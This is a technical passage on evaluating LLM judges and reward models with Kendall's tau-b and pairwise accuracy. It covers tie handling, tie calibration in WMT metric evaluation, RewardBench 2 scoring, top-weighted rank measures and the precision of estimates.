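Tau-b is undefined when the judge gives every response to a prompt the same score, though Gazeel reports it as zero. In practice, researchers drop such prompts from the average. Deutsch and colleagues call this the "NaN problem", after the "not a number" value that software returns, and note that Pearson's and Spearman's correlations have it too.

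Dropping prompts would be harmless if they were a random sample, but a judge is most likely to tie everything when the responses are close in quality and hard to rank. Each judge then gets an average over the prompts it found easier. Deutsch and colleagues found a case in the results of the 2022 translation workshop. MaTESe had a higher tau-b than Metric-X, a metric trained to predict human scores, but its average covered far fewer source segments:

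| Treatment of undefined values | MaTESe | Metric-X |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them for each metric separately | 0.281 (773 segments) | 0.270 (1,133 segments) |
| Use only the 773 segments where both have a value | 0.281 | 0.296 |
| Score them as zero over 1,133 segments | 0.192 | 0.270 |

The last row follows from the other two, assuming the 773 segments are among the 1,133. Under the same assumption, Metric-X averages about 0.21 on the 360 segments that MaTESe lost. Those segments were harder, and MaTESe led only because its average excluded them.

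A metric's developers could exploit this. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated it by dividing the range of Metric-X's scores into buckets of equal width and replacing each score with its bucket number. With only a few buckets, many segments dropped out, and the average tau-b of the rest rose far above the original. Part of the rise may come from the segments that stayed in, since tying close pairs can also raise tau-b within a segment. The demonstration doesn't separate the two effects, but a developer could use either.

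Using only the prompts where every judge has a defined value makes the comparison fair, but it drops the hardest prompts from every judge's score. It also means that adding one coarse judge to a leaderboard changes all the other judges' scores. Scoring undefined values as zero keeps the set of prompts fixed. Zero is also a sensible value for a judge that ties every response, because best-of-n with that judge is a random pick.

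Deutsch and colleagues considered scoring undefined correlations as zero, but objected that this penalises a metric for tying everything even when the human scores are all tied, or nearly so. Treating ties in the gold ranking separately from ties by the judge meets most of this objection. If the gold ranking ties every response, tau-b is undefined for every judge, and the prompt should be left out. If only the judge ties everything, the prompt should count as zero. This rule still penalises a judge that ties eight responses of almost equal quality, though the judge would also lose if it ranked them at random.

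Reporting coverage, the number of prompts behind each average, is worthwhile under any of these rules. A reader who sees that one average covers 773 prompts and another covers 1,133 knows not to compare them directly, though reporting coverage doesn't correct the averages. Tie-aware accuracy avoids the problem because it has a value for every prompt, including those where the gold ranking ties everything.

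### Tie calibration

Tie-aware accuracy, however, penalizes metrics trained to predict scores, because they output long decimals and almost never tie. They get nearly every gold tie wrong, even when two translations' scores differ by only 0.001, which hardly indicates a preference. On the English-German data, Metric-X's accuracy was only 0.325, well below the 0.534 from giving every translation the same score.

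Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat small gaps as ties, and choose the cutoff with a procedure they call tie calibration:

1. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, calculate the absolute difference between the judge's scores.
2. Sort the pairs from all prompts together, from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with a threshold of zero, so that only exact ties count, and calculate tie-aware accuracy.
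4. Raise the threshold to the next difference in the list. Pairs with that difference become judge ties, correct if the gold ranking ties them and wrong if it doesn't. Update the accuracy.
5. Continue to the end of the list and keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

Judge 2 in the six-item example scores the items 0 to 5, so its possible thresholds are whole numbers:

| Threshold | Correctly ordered pairs | Correct ties | Tie-aware accuracy |
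|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 |

Calibration raises judge 2's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67. It can't raise it further because judge 2 scores equal items as far apart as unequal ones. A judge that gave items A through D nearly identical scores would gain much more from calibration.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, but the search doesn't need all of them. When Deutsch and colleagues used a random 10% of the pairs to find the threshold, accuracy changed by at most 0.00004.

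The choice of measure had a large effect on the rankings of 18 metrics for English-German. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality score and so is an LLM judge, came first, third, sixth or 15th:

| Metric | Pairs tied | Tau-b | 2010 variant | Accuracy before calibration | Accuracy after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.567 (3rd) | 0.573 (6th) |
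| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (1st) | 0.582 (4th) |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.325 (11th) | 0.605 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.258 (5th) | 0.366 (2nd) | 0.325 (12th) | 0.594 (3rd) |
| Same score for everything | 100% | 0 (17th) | −1 (18th) | 0.534 (4th) | 0.534 (18th) |

GEMBA-GPT-4's first place under tau-b is probably partly due to its ties. It tied about as many pairs as MaTESe, so it must also have lost some segments, though the paper doesn't give the number. Its 15th place under the 2010 variant is no better a guide to its quality, because that variant counts every tie as an error when the gold ranking separates the pair and gives no credit for pairs tied in both rankings.

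Calibrated accuracy can hide a bad metric because its range is narrow. A high enough threshold ties every pair, so no metric should score below the share of gold ties, and all 18 metrics scored between 0.534 and 0.605. The metric REUSE had a negative tau-b, meaning it ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, but calibration raised its accuracy to 0.534 by tying nearly every pair.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge is good at finding ties or at ordering responses. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting the two separately, as precision and recall:

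| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | T_gj / (T_gj + T_j) | T_gj / (T_gj + T_g) |
| Correct order | C / P_j | C / P_g |

At almost every threshold on the same data, COMET-22 was much better at predicting ties than at ordering the remaining pairs. The second row matters more for someone who uses a judge for best-of-n.

### Objections to calibration

Tie calibration sets its threshold on the same data it then uses to score the metric. Deutsch and colleagues argue that this gives every metric the same advantage, and they tested the effect by choosing the threshold on another year's data. For English-German, the accuracy of BLEURT-20, another trained metric, changed by about 2% of its value. For Chinese-English, the thresholds didn't transfer, probably because people tied 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other.

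Even the smaller change, two per cent of BLEURT-20's accuracy, is about 0.011, which is almost as much as the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking of 18 metrics (0.012). One threshold can't overfit much to 120,000 pairs, but overfitting is a greater risk on a judge benchmark with a few hundred prompts.

Threshold ties aren't transitive, so two responses can both tie with a third but not with each other. Urbano and Marrero warned about this in 2017, and Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge it, adding that tests of statistical significance between pairs have the same property. This doesn't harm an accuracy calculated one pair at a time. But the calibrated verdicts no longer form a ranking, so software that calculates tau-b from two lists of scores can't use them.

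A fixed threshold also treats a gap of 0.1 the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change. On Chinese-English, calibration mostly created Metric-X ties between high-scoring translations, which fits the human ratings, where most ties are between error-free translations.

The most serious criticism came in 2024, when *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, the paper that introduced the sentinel metrics, concluded that the workshop's procedure favoured metrics with continuous scores. Calibration can create ties but can't break them, so a metric with long decimals can be given the number of ties that maximises its accuracy on the test set, while a metric with coarse scores keeps at least the ties it started with. For English-German, for example, calibration added 0.28 to Metric-X's accuracy,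 0.006 to GEMBA-GPT-4's and nothing to MaTESe's.

The sentinel results were another reason for caution, since the sentinel whose only input is the translation ranked sixth on calibrated accuracy. DiIanni and Deutsch, one of whom had helped to invent tie calibration, treated such high rankings as evidence against a measure. The same sentinel ranked 16th under the replacement they proposed.

That replacement, Pairwise Difference Pearson, correlates the metric's score differences between translations of the same source with the gold differences. It needs no rule for ties, because a gold tie is a difference of zero. A metric loses almost nothing for scoring two tied translations slightly apart, and loses more as the gap widens. Tau-b is the Pearson correlation of the signs of these differences, so the new measure is close to a tau-b that keeps their sizes. But it lacks the main advantage of rank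 correlations, because stretching one end of a judge's scale now changes the result.

### What machine translation uses now

The workshop has changed its treatment of ties repeatedly:

| Years | Measure for single translations | Metric ties a gold-separated pair | Gold ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T_j) / P_g | counts as an error | left out |
| 2013 | Gamma | left out | left out |
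| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / P_g, which is Somers' D | earns nothing | left out |
| 2021–2022 | Tau-b | earns nothing | small penalty for separating them |
| 2023–2025 | Tie-aware accuracy with calibration | counts as an error | credit for tying them |
| 2026 | Pairwise Difference Pearson | difference of zero | difference of zero |

Some of these changes followed a change in what gold ties meant. Until 2020 the organisers left gold ties out, partly to avoid penalising a metric for small differences between translations that people had tied. Once experts were marking errors, a tie was more informative about quality, and ignoring it became harder to justify.

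*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the last results under calibrated accuracy. Trained metrics and LLM judges both did worse on single translations than YiSi-1 and chrF. YiSi-1 compares a translation with a human reference by the similarity of word meanings, and chrF counts the strings of characters they share. YiSi-1 averaged 0.558 over the 14 language pairs with references. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.489 and Claude 4 averaged 0.352, although both LLMs were among the best at ranking whole translation systems.

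Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest several causes, including harder and longer source texts. Ties may be another. The sentinel that uses only the source gives all translations of it the same score, so its accuracy of 0.193 implies that people tied only about 19% of pairs. Most human scores that year were on a scale from 0 to 100, which produces fewer ties than counting errors.

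When gold ties are rare, a judge with coarse scores loses a lot of accuracy through its own ties. Suppose two judges are each right on 68% of the gold-separated pairs they order. One never ties, so its accuracy is 0.807 × 0.68 = 0.55. The other ties 40% of pairs, regardless of whether people tied them. Its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.193 + 0.6 × 0.807 × 0.68 = 0.41, and calibration can't fix this. Lavie and colleagues don't report how often each judge tied, so it's only a guess that this affected GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.

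They write that the sentinels ranked low, as sentinels should. This is true of the overall ranking, but on single translations the sentinel that sees only the translation averaged 0.494, slightly above GPT-4.1. Either GPT-4.1 was very bad at comparing translations, or calibrated accuracy measured that ability poorly.

In 2026 the organisers switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson, according to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models from Tencent's Hunyuan team that reproduces the official scores. LLM judges now did much better than the older metrics. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, against 0.610 for COMET-22 and 0.601 for chrF. The improvement can't be attributed to the new measure alone, because the judges were newer models and the human scoring had also changed. According to the task description from WMT (2026), annotators would see three translations at once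 and score each from 0 to 100, which should make their scores easier to compare.

A separate task at the 2026 workshop dealt directly with the most common kind of gold tie, between error-free translations. Participants had to identify which translations had no errors. WMT asked those who submitted ordinary quality scores to name a cutoff above which a translation would count as error-free. Unlike a calibrated threshold, this cutoff had to be set before the human scores existed. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes a system for automatic translation evaluation, used a similar gold standard during development, counting a translation as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors.

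Tau-b is still used in the field. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a 2026 competition at a conference on spoken language translation, uses it to compare translations of the same source. The human scores run from 0 to 100, so gold ties should be fairly rare. But tau-b is still undefined for a source if the metric gives all its translations the same score, and the track's description doesn't cover this case.

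## How tau-b differs from accuracy

Most reward model benchmarks report accuracy instead of tau-b. When neither ranking has ties, both measures put judges in the same order, because tau-b equals 2 × accuracy − 1. When there are ties, accuracy can be defined in several ways, and a judge that scores higher than another under one definition can score lower on tau-b.

### Types of pairwise accuracy

In the five-response example, the gold ranking separates nine pairs. The judge orders five of them correctly and one wrongly, and ties the other three. Its accuracy depends on what happens to those three:

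| Treatment of judge ties | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | C / (C + D) | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| Count them as half right | (C + T_j/2) / P_g | 6.5/9 = 0.722 |
| Count them as errors | C / P_g | 5/9 = 0.556 |

Tie-aware accuracy, which also includes the gold tie, is 5/10. A paper could therefore report the same verdicts as 50% or 83% correct.

If accuracy leaves out judge ties, a judge can raise its score by tying hard pairs, a weakness gamma shares. Counting ties as errors instead lets a judge raise its score by replacing ties with guesses. Half credit favors neither tying nor random guessing, because it gives the accuracy the judge would have on average if it broke its ties with a coin toss.

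The choice can change the size of an improvement as well as the score. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge for direct comparisons instead of separate scores removed most of its ties. If the published percentages also hold for the pairs with a gold order, the three accuracies are roughly:

| Treatment of judge ties | Separate scores | Direct comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
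| Leave them out | 75% | 81% | 6 |
| Count them as half right | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| Count them as errors | 30% | 78% | 48 |

Many benchmarks implicitly count judge ties as errors. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. Each prompt has one response that follows the user's preferences and one that ignores them, and a reward model is correct only if it gives the first a strictly higher score. This rule hardly affects reward models that output long decimals, which rarely tie, but it would heavily penalize a judge that scores in whole numbers.

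Preference benchmarks often lack gold ties because their makers keep only pairs with a clear preference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), for example, excludes ties from its pairwise tests and reports plain accuracy.

### Picking the best of four

RewardBench 2 measures accuracy on sets of four responses. In five of its six subsets, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the judge has to score the correct one highest. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, compared with 50% on pairs. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower chance level leaves a wider range between guessing and a good score.

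Best-of-4 accuracy uses less of the ranking than tau-b does because it treats second, third and last place alike. On a prompt with one correct response and three incorrect ones, a reward model that gives no tied scores has a tau-b of 0.707 if it ranks the correct response first, 0.236 if second, −0.236 if third and −0.707 if last. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B picked the correct response on 41.9% of the prompts that test precise instructions. Its mean tau-b on those prompts could be as high as 0.43 if the correct response came second every time it lost, or as low as −0.11 if it came last every time.

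LLM judges often give several responses the same rating, so Malik and colleagues give a judge partial credit when the correct response ties for the top rating. The credit equals the chance of picking the correct response at random from those tied, so a judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie, and a quarter if all four responses tie. A judge that rates everything 7 out of 10 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. Malik and colleagues also tried showing the judge all four responses at once and asking for the best, and reported whichever method worked better for each judge.

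*Open Rubric System* (2026) scores the same benchmark differently. Its judge compares the correct response with each of the others, in both orders. The result is a win if the correct response beats all three, a loss if any of them beats it, and a tie otherwise. A judge that can't separate the correct response from one rival therefore gets a tie, as does one that can't separate it from any, whereas partial credit would give them 0.5 and 0.25. Scores under the two rules are not strictly comparable.

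### The Ties subset

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on both whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one and whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.8, "violet" 4.5 and the wrong answer "brown" 2.0. It passes both tests, because the correct answers are at least 2.5 points above the wrong one and at most 0.5 points apart. If "red" scored 8.0 instead, the correct answers would be up to 3.5 points apart and the model would fail the second test. Training with that model would push a language model towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

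Tau-b is 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.707 in both cases because the order is the same. It penalises a reward model for any difference between the scores of equally good answers, even 0.001. The Ties subset penalises only large differences, which suits reward models better because they almost never give two responses exactly the same score.

Malik and colleagues average the six subsets with equal weight, so Ties makes up a sixth of the final score but has only 5% of the prompts. This can change how reward models rank. Their own 70-billion-parameter model averages 76.1 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B averages 75.5. Without Ties, the averages would be 73.6 and 77.1.

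### Converting accuracy to tau-b

Tau-b has an exact relation to the accuracy that counts judge ties as half right. Call this accuracy a. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (2C + T_j)/P_g − 1 = (2C + T_j − C − D − T_j)/P_g = (C − D)/P_g,

which is Somers' D. Tau-b has the same numerator but divides it by √(P_g × P_j), so

tau-b = (2a − 1) × √(P_g / P_j).

In the five-response example, a is 6.5/9, so 2a − 1 is 0.444. Multiplying by √(9/7) gives 0.504, as before.

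If four of eight responses are correct and the judge never ties, √(P_g / P_j) is √(16/28), or 0.756, so an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a tau-b of 0.8 × 0.756 = 0.605. With no gold ties, the same accuracy would correspond to a tau-b of 0.8. The formula is exact for a single prompt or for counts summed over prompts, but only approximate for averages over prompts, because the proportion of ties varies between prompts.

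For a given gold ranking, P_g is fixed, so two judges with the same a can differ in tau-b only if they differ in P_j. If a is above 0.5, the judge that ties more pairs gets the higher tau-b.

Suppose people rank five responses without ties, which gives ten pairs to compare. Judge X orders eight pairs correctly and two wrongly. Judge Y gives the best two responses the same score and the other three the same lower score, so it orders the six pairs between the groups correctly and ties the other four.

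| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| C, D, T_j | 8, 2, 0 | 6, 0, 4 |
| Accuracy, judge ties half right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy, judge ties as errors | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy, judge ties left out | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Tau-b | 6/√(10 × 10) = 0.60 | 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.775 |

Judge X has higher accuracy when ties count as errors, and the two judges have equal accuracy when ties count as half right. Judge Y has the higher tau-b because it makes no mistakes on the pairs it decides.

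None of these figures is enough to choose a judge, because the choice also depends on how the judge will be used. For preference optimization, Y would supply six correct training pairs, and X would supply eight correct and two wrong. For best-of-5, Y would choose at random between the best two responses. X would return the best response every time if both its errors were near the bottom of the ranking, but it would return the third-best if its errors came from ranking that response first.

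### A reversal in published results

Chen and colleagues report tau-b alongside tie-aware accuracy in their test of generated rubrics. On the 150 legal questions, the two measures disagree about a specialised rubric writer and a general language model:

| Rubric writer | Tau-b | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RubricARROW-8B | 0.301 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.184 | 0.446 |

Ties can explain most of this. If the expert scores had no ties and every question were typical, the figures would mean that RubricARROW-8B's rubrics gave different scores to about 35% of pairs and ordered 76% of those correctly, while Qwen3-14B's gave different scores to about 73% and ordered 61% of those correctly. With half credit for ties, their accuracies would be almost equal, at 59% and 58%. The estimate is rough because the tau-b average leaves out questions on which a rubric gave every response the same score.

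On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest tau-b (0.434, against 0.413 for GenRubric-8B), but GenRubric-8B has higher accuracy (0.644 against 0.622). On 41% of questions, every response GenRubric-8B placed first was a top response, compared with 21% for Claude. GenRubric-8B is therefore the better choice of rubric for best-of-n here, despite its lower tau-b.

### What tau-b adds

A judge whose scores are unrelated to quality has an expected tau-b of zero, however many responses there are and however often it ties. Chance accuracy is 50% on pairs but 25% on sets of four, so a score of 40% is worse than guessing on pairs and much better than guessing on sets of four. If judge ties count as errors, a judge that ties 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest gets 30%. In the overall-judgment results of Wen and colleagues, InternLM2-20B-Reward has a tau-b of 0.040, which is clearly close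 to chance. The corresponding accuracy without ties, 52%, might look like a modest success to a reader who didn't know the format.

Tau-b uses the whole ranking, unlike best-of-4 accuracy. It also includes gold ties, which ordinary pairwise accuracy ignores. If a good judge ranks one answer above another when both have the same gold grade, its tau-b falls but its accuracy doesn't. This penalty is useful only if the two answers really are equally good.

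### What accuracy adds

An accuracy of 80% means that the judge is right four times out of five, and the reader only needs to know how ties were treated. Tau-b depends on both the judge's errors and the number of ties in each ranking, so a reader can't work out how often the judge is right from a tau-b of 0.6 alone unless there are no ties.

Accuracy also works on isolated pairs. If each prompt has only one pair, and the gold ranking doesn't tie it, tau-b is 1 when the judge is right, −1 when it is wrong and undefined when it ties the pair, so tau-b adds nothing to accuracy. If undefined values count as zero, the average tau-b is 2a − 1, where a is accuracy with half credit for ties. If researchers drop them, it is twice the accuracy on decided pairs, minus 1. The best result in *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini-3-Flash's 75.9% accuracy on questions about lifestyle and personal development,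 would become an average tau-b of 0.52 if the judge never tied.

Another advantage of accuracy is that researchers can split it by type of pair. Overall accuracy is the average of the parts, weighted by their number of pairs. In the five-response example, the judge's accuracy with half credit is 3/5 on pairs one grade apart and 3.5/4 on pairs further apart, or 6.5/9 overall. Tau-b doesn't split this way because the square root in its denominator depends on all the pairs.

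Splitting accuracy by the gap between reference scores can show whether a judge fails on responses with similar scores or on those with obvious differences. In Landesberg's direct comparisons, accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Ma and colleagues split their results by subject instead. The reward model internlm2-7b-reward was nearly as accurate as Gemini-3-Flash on questions about society and culture (75.0% versus 75.5%), but less accurate on questions about art and entertainment (66.0% versus 72.4%).

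### Errors at the top

Tau-b and pairwise accuracy both ignore where in the ranking an error occurs. A judge that ranks eight responses perfectly except for swapping the best two orders 27 of 28 pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 96% and its tau-b is 26/28 = 0.929. A judge that swaps only the worst two gets the same scores, but in best-of-8 selection it picks the best response, while the first judge picks the second-best.

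AP correlation gives more weight to the top. Its name comes from average precision, a measure of search results that penalises irrelevant documents more when they appear near the top. To calculate it, go down the judge's ranking from the second position. At each position i, find the share of the i − 1 responses above it that belong there according to the gold ranking. The coefficient is twice the average of these shares, minus 1:

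AP correlation = 2/(n − 1) × Σ [correctly placed above i / (i − 1)] − 1, summed over i from 2 to n.

If the judge swaps the best two of eight responses, the share of higher-ranked responses that belong above the one at a given position is 0 at the second position and 1 at the other six, so AP correlation is 2 × 6/7 − 1 = 0.714. If it swaps the worst two, only the last share falls, to 6/7, and AP correlation is 0.959. In a six-item example by Urbano and Marrero, a ranking that puts the third-best item first and also swaps the last two has a tau of 0.6 but an AP correlation of 0.32.

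Vigna's weighted tau is a more general approach that gives each pair a weight and replaces the counts in the tau-b formula with sums of weights, so it handles ties as tau-b does. In the version Vigna recommends, a pair's weight is the sum of 1/rank for its two responses. Among eight responses, the top two have a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and the bottom two have a weight of 1/7 + 1/8, or about 0.27. Vigna adds the terms because multiplying them would make a swap of the first and last responses count for very little.

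The ranks could come from either ranking, so Vigna calculates the coefficient once with each and averages the results. SciPy's `weightedtau` function does this by default. The table compares the measures on four mistakes a judge could make with eight responses:

| Judge's mistake | Tau | AP correlation | Weighted tau | Best-of-8 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the best two | 0.929 | 0.714 | 0.842 | second-best |
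| Swaps the worst two | 0.929 | 0.959 | 0.972 | best |
| Ranks the best response last | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.359 | second-best |
| Ranks the worst response first | 0.500 | 0.259 | 0.359 | worst |

AP correlation matches the best-of-8 results most closely. Weighted tau gives the last two mistakes the same value, although best-of-8 returns the second-best response after the first mistake and the worst response after the second. This happens because weighted tau averages over the two rankings. Using only the judge's ranks would give 0.635 for the first mistake and 0.084 for the second.

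### Costs of top-weighted measures

The choice of weights can determine the result. Vigna compared two rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages, one by number of incoming links and the other by PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages. The two rankings had similar pages at the top, but their ordinary tau was only 0.75. Weighted tau was 0.95 with the recommended weights, 0.76 with weights that fell more slowly, and 1.00, after rounding, with weights that fell faster. A benchmark that uses weighted tau should therefore fix the weights before seeing any results.

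Ties are the main difficulty with AP correlation, because the original definition assumes there are none. Urbano and Marrero provide two versions that allow ties. One is meant for a gold ranking without ties and averages the coefficient over every possible order of the judge's tied responses. The other allows ties in both rankings. It skips pairs within a tied group, treats each ranking in turn as the correct one and averages the two results. This makes it symmetric, but it no longer depends only on the top of the judge's ranking.

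For best-of-n, the most direct measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge's first choice is the best response. It ignores the rest of the ranking, so choosing the second-best response counts the same as choosing the worst. It also depends on how ties for first place are scored, and such ties occurred on 99% of prompts in Landesberg's main test. If the best response ties with one other for first place, the judge scores 0.5 under RewardBench 2's partial credit but zero under the top-1 consistency used by Chen and colleagues.

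### The size of quality differences

Tau-b, pairwise accuracy and the top-weighted measures use only the order of the gold grades, so they give the same score whether the second-best response is almost as good as the best or much worse.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that agreed with simulated people on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in which comparisons they got wrong. They then used the Bradley-Terry model to combine each judge's verdicts into a ranking. The ranking's correlation with the gold ranking fell sharply as the errors moved from close pairs to pairs far apart in quality, even though accuracy stayed the same.

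Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two items are 0.2 apart in strength, the better one wins only 55% of the time, so a wrong verdict is unsurprising and changes the ranking little. If they are 3 apart, the better one should win 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict is much stronger evidence for the wrong order.

Brocai and Becker also tested six LLM judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability. Each judge received its pairs in both orders. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict both times on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. If contradictions counted as errors, Gemma's accuracy could not exceed 22%. Its final ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.676 with the teachers' ranking, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 0.691. Gemma's verdicts conflicted on 91% of pairs in the quarter closest in readability and 54% in the quarter furthest apart, and its consistent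 verdicts recovered much of the order.

Some researchers recommend evaluating judges on the rankings they produce instead of their agreement on single pairs. This is good advice when a judge's many comparisons go into one ranking, because errors on close pairs can then cancel out. Those errors have less chance to cancel out among four responses to one prompt. If the responses also come from the same model, most pairs may be close, so a judge that can't separate close pairs will be of little use.

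Weighting each pair by the gap between its gold grades is a simple way to include the size of differences. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports this weighted accuracy alongside Kendall's tau and plain accuracy when testing methods for combining crowdworkers' comparisons. In the five-response example, the gaps of the nine gold-separated pairs add up to 14, and those of the correctly ordered pairs add up to 9, so weighted accuracy is 9/14, or 64%. Unweighted accuracy is lower, at 56%, because the judge's ties and its one error are mostly on close pairs.

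Weighted accuracy assumes that the gold grades are evenly spaced as well as ordered, so that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4. Shejole and colleagues also point out that the result depends on how the grades are distributed. If a rubric with penalty points gave the worst response −10 instead of 1, weighted accuracy in the example would rise from 64% to 91% without any change in the judge's verdicts.

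## How precise a tau-b estimate is

Four responses without ties make six pairs, so tau can take only seven values. Swapping two neighbours turns one concordant pair into a discordant one, which lowers C − D by 2 and tau by 2/6, or 1/3.

Chance also has a large effect on short lists. If the judge's ranking is unrelated to the gold ranking and neither has ties, tau averages zero and its variance is

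2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

The formula comes from counting the discordant pairs, D, one response at a time. We take the responses in gold order and insert each into the judge's order of the earlier ones. The i-th response can be out of order with anywhere from 0 to i − 1 of them. If the judge's order is random, each of these counts is equally likely, whatever happened in the earlier steps, so the i-th step adds (i² − 1)/12 to the variance of D. Adding up the steps and rescaling from D to tau gives the formula.

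| Responses | Effect of one swap of neighbours | Standard deviation, one prompt | Standard error, 100 prompts | Standard error, 842 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.49 | 0.049 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.095 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

With seven responses, a judge that guesses gets a tau-b above 0.3 or below −0.3 on more than a third of prompts. Averaging over prompts helps because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation, here 0.317, divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Over 842 prompts, the size of IF-RewardBench, that gives 0.317/√842 = 0.011. The actual standard error for IF-RewardBench is probably larger, since only about half of its pairs have a gold order.

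### What ties change

Ties leave fewer pairs to compare. If t stands for the size of each group of tied responses in the gold ranking and u for the same in the judge's, the variance of C − D for unrelated rankings is the sum of three terms:

- [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σt(t − 1)(2t + 5) − Σu(u − 1)(2u + 5)] / 18
- Σt(t − 1)(t − 2) × Σu(u − 1)(u − 2) / (9n(n − 1)(n − 2))
- Σt(t − 1) × Σu(u − 1) / (2n(n − 1))

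Dividing the sum by P_g × P_j gives the variance of tau-b. In the five-response example, the gold ranking has one tied group of two and the judge's ranking has one tied group of three. The terms are 12, 0 and 0.3, so the variance is 12.3/63 = 0.195 and the standard deviation is 0.44, compared with 0.41 for five responses without ties.

When the gold ranking only marks responses right or wrong and the judge never ties, the variance simplifies to 2(n + 1)/(3n(n − 1)), however many responses are right. For eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33. If only one of them is right, a perfect ranking scores 0.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the score of 0 expected from guessing.

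These formulas describe a judge that guesses. SciPy's p-value for tau-b also tests only whether the two rankings are unrelated, so it is not a margin of error for a judge that clearly does better than guessing. The standard error of such a judge's mean tau-b is the standard deviation of its per-prompt values divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. It reflects both chance and real differences between prompts. Since tau-b stays between −1 and 1, the standard error for a mean of m can't be much more than √(1 − m²)/√n. For Gemini-3-Flash's mean of 0.513 over 842 prompts, that limit is 0.030.

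### Pairs are not separate trials

A benchmark with 842 prompts and seven responses each has 17,682 pairs. Treating them as independent coin tosses would give a guessing judge's tau a standard error of 0.0075, which is about a third too low. Pairs that share a response aren't independent, because a judge that overrates one response tends to get several of its pairs wrong together. For unrelated rankings of n responses without ties, the variance is (2n + 5)/9 times the coin-toss variance. The 21 pairs among seven responses therefore give about as much precision as 10 independent pairs, and the 190 pairs among twenty responses give as much as 38.

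The problem also affects accuracy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051, and a 95% interval would run from 50% to 70%. On tau's scale, 60% accuracy is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.10.

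The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. The standard deviation of all 19 scores is about 5 points, which is what guessing would produce, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that any model has better judgment than the others. There is some separate evidence for Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

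The actual uncertainty is probably larger than 5 points, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can get ten answers wrong. Baig and colleagues set the limit at ten pairs per proposal after finding one proposal in 40 of their original 166 pairs. The 77% estimate of human agreement also depends on which pairs they removed to meet that limit. Random removals gave estimates from 70% to 82%.

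### Intervals and comparisons between judges

The simplest way to respect these dependencies is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. The unit to redraw is the whole prompt. To compare two judges on 842 prompts:

1. Calculate both judges' tau-b on every prompt, using the same rule for undefined values.
2. Draw 842 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep both judges' values for each prompt drawn.
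3. Average each judge's values and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the lead, and the middle 95% of each judge's averages is that judge's own interval.

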